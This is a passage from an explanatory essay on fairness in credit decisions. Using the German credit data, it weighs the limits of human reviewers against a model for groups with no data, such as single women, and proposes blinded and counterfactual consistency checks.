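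There is less evidence that reviewers make fairer decisions about individuals. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026), participants used the features in the German data to set their own fairness criteria and choose how much unfairness they would tolerate. A prototype then calculated whether a model met their criteria. This could help a lender decide which people to compare, but does not measure whether a reviewer would treat a single woman better than the model would.

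Reviewers can also be the reason a group is empty. Clerks, for example, decided who entered the German data. The model has no data on single women, and a reviewer who has never dealt with any has no experience to draw on and may rely on a stereotype instead. One case also cannot show how accurate the reviewer is for the group.

Consistency is easier to check, because it doesn't depend on outcomes. A lender could give the same application to two reviewers without telling either what the other decided, and could add copies that change the applicant to a married man. If the reviewers disagree with each other, or approve the man and refuse the woman, the lender has a problem to investigate before anyone knows who would repay. If they approve her, whether she repays will become the lender's first record for the group.
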